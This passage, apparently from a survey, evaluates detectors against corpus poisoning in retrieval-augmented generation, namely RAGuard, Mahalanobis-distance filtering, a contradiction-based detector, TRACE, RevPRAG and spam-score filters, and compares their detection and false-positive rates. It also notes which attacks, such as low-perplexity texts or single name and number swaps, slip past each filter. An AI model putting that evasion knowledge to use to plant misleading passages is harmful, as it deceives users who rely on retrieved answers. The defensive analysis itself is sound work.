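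Neither attack checked its texts against RAGuard's limits, whereas SilentRetrieval checked its texts against its own perplexity limit, so the two attacks are a mild test of RAGuard. Confundo, which Hu and colleagues published four months after RAGuard, would be a harder test because its texts have low perplexity, so PM would flag few of them.

The paper adds a proof that RAGuard keeps answers accurate, but two of its steps are doubtful. The proof multiplies the miss rates of the three tests, which is valid only if the tests fail independently, but a fluent text is likely to pass both PD and PM. The proof also assumes that poison is no more common among the retrieved passages than in the corpus. Zou and colleagues' 500 planted texts made up less than 0.02% of the NQ corpus, yet they took most of the top five places for the questions they targeted.

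### Three detectors that use other evidence

*On the Vulnerability of Applying Retrieval-Augmented Generation within Knowledge-Intensive Application Domains* (Xian, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) measures how far a document lies from known clean documents in the retriever's embedding space. *Trustworthy RAG* (Giri, Hasan and colleagues, 2026) combines repetition, odd formatting and contradictions with other signs. *Tracing Target Answers in Poisoned Retrieval Corpora via Token Influence Attribution* (Chen, Chen and colleagues, 2026) develops TRACE, which looks for the words that drive the model's answer.

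| | Defender needs | Detection rate | False-positive rate | Not tested on |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Xian and colleagues | The retriever, and clean documents for the questions to protect | Over 98% on their own attack, over 95% on PoisonedRAG | About 5% of the reference documents by design; no separate test | Poison adapted to the filter |
| Giri and colleagues | A model that detects contradictions, and clean examples for setting the threshold | 40% | 0% | PoisonedRAG and other optimised texts |
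| TRACE | Access to the answering model's internal calculations | 88.1% | 13.2% | Any attack except PoisonedRAG |

The rates are not comparable because Xian and colleagues counted documents, while the other two teams counted questions or samples in which the detector raised an alarm.

### Distance from clean documents

The attack that Xian and colleagues studied adds unrelated or harmful text to a copy of a medical question. The addition barely weakens the match with the question. Clean passages are a looser match: with one common retriever, their embeddings were typically at an angle of about 70 degrees to the question's. Poison therefore tends to lie apart from the clean passages, and the filter measures the gap with the squared Mahalanobis distance,

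distance = (x − μ)ᵀ Σ⁻¹ (x − μ),

where x is the document's embedding, μ is the average embedding of the clean reference documents and Σ describes how widely those documents spread in each direction. For example, suppose the clean embeddings have a standard deviation of 4 from east to west and 1 from north to south. A document 4 units east of the centre has a distance of (4 ÷ 4)² = 1, while one 4 units north has a distance of (4 ÷ 1)² = 16. Ordinary straight-line distance would treat them alike.

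The filter flags a document whose distance exceeds that of 95% of the reference documents. A clean document on a subject missing from the reference set might also lie far away, but Xian and colleagues report no false-positive rate for new documents. With the retriever Contriever, the length of the embedding vector alone also detected more than 95% of the poison. Xian and colleagues suspect that Contriever gives longer texts longer vectors, so in those cases the Mahalanobis filter may also have been measuring text length.

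The false sentence about the Elmford footbridge would be a much harder case, because its embedding is almost the same as the true one's.

### Repetition, formatting and contradiction

Giri and colleagues' detector looks for five signs in the retrieved documents:

- phrases that give the language model orders or announce a contradiction
- excessive capitals and suspicious repetition
- contradiction between the two halves of a document
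- contradiction between documents
- a meaning far from that of the other documents.

It combines the resulting poison score with measures of how well the documents support the model's answer and how well they agree with one another.

The main test had 85 clean samples and 15 poisoned ones, with several kinds of poison. The full system caught six of the 15 and raised no false alarms. The poison score by itself caught eight but raised two false alarms. With so few poisoned samples, the full system's true detection rate could be from about 20% to 64%. The measured rate may also be too low, since a sample counted as missed even if the retriever never returned the poisoned document.

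Detection rates varied widely by type of poison. The system caught every inserted instruction, 53% of added contradictions and 20% of texts with misleading qualifiers. It caught none of the texts in which only a name or number had changed, as in the Elmford case.

In a second test, on 40 rules for writing secure software, the system did catch 58% of such swaps, apparently because they clashed with other rules. But the published precision implies that it also flagged about 25% of the clean samples.

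The results also depend on which language model writes the answers. When Qwen 3.5 replaced Llama 3.3, the system wrongly flagged 21 to 23 of the 85 clean samples, because Qwen's cautious phrasing made its answers look poorly supported. On FEVER, a collection of claims to verify, the system was right 73% of the time, compared with the 85% it would have achieved by calling every sample clean.

### Words that drive the answer

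TRACE works on the five passages retrieved for a question. It measures how strongly each word in a passage influences the model's tendency to begin an answer with "Yes, the answer is:". It ignores punctuation, common words and words from the question, and keeps the five most influential words in each passage. TRACE treats a word or phrase as suspect if it appears in at least four passages. It then finds which words most influence the model's tendency to produce the suspect phrase, and raises an alarm if the same part of that phrase is influential in at least three passages.

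If five planted passages all date the Elmford footbridge to 1962, "1962" should stand out in each, so TRACE can reveal the attacker's intended answer as well as the attack. In a more sensitive setting, which required agreement among three passages in the first step and two in the second, it did so for about 90% of NQ and MS MARCO questions and over 70% of HotpotQA questions.

Clean passages can also agree with each other, and TRACE can then raise a false alarm. It did so 39% of the time on 17 sets of clean passages chosen because at least three passages in each gave the right answer. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that TRACE detects agreement but does not check whether the answer is true. This is a weakness because a well-sourced fact should appear in several good passages.

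The false-positive rate also rose with the number of passages retrieved, from 13% with five to 58% with ten and 85% with 20, because the rule still required only four to agree. When one passage in five was poisoned, the detection rate fell to 10%. Looser settings raised it to 68%, but would also cause more false alarms.

Another approach detects poisoning from the model's activations, the numbers it computes internally while it prepares an answer. *RevPRAG* (Tan, Luan and colleagues, 2024) reports a detection rate of about 98% and a false positive rate of about 1%. Its detector needs examples of poisoned answers to train on, so it may be less reliable against new attacks, as trained text classifiers were.

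### Would a spam score still add anything?

None of the studies of RAGuard, TRACE, Xian and colleagues' filter or Giri and colleagues' detector measured what a spam score would add. Giri and colleagues came closest, because one of their detector's five signs includes repetition, but they tested the signs only as a group.

*TriShieldRAG* (2026) shows how such a combination could work. Its filter has a score p for repeated keywords and limited vocabulary, a score a for suspicious patterns, and a score o for how far a document lies from the centre of the corpus. It blocks a document if the largest of

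p, a and 0.7 × o + 0.3 × (the larger of p and a)

is at least 0.5. A document with o = 0.6 and no other suspicious signs scores 0.42 and gets through. If its repetition score is 0.4, the total becomes 0.42 + 0.12 = 0.54 and the filter blocks it, although neither signal would have been enough without the other. Unlike the 2008 spamicity score, p does not take account of how rare the repeated words are.

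Rarity also has a drawback, since the same document could look suspicious in one corpus and ordinary in another. *Semantic Chameleon* (2026) examines a score based on the average rarity of a document's words and points out that "injection" and "exfiltration" are rare in general collections but common in technical security texts.

In RAGuard's published results on NQ, the filter missed 3.8% of PoisonedRAG's poisoned passages and flagged 2.8% of clean ones. The spam filter in the FlippedRAG study flagged 7.2% of clean documents at its best threshold for PoisonedRAG. If a system removed everything that either filter flagged and these rates held, adding the spam filter to RAGuard could raise detection by at most 3.8 points, while the false-positive rate would rise to between 7.2% and 10.0%.

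A spam score adds more when combined with TRACE. It is computed for each document separately, so it doesn't depend on how many texts an attacker plants. It also counts the question's words, which TRACE excludes by design. A spam score might therefore catch a single planted text that contains a copied question, which TRACE would probably miss.

Testing this would require comparing a filter with and without the spam score at the same overall false-positive rate.
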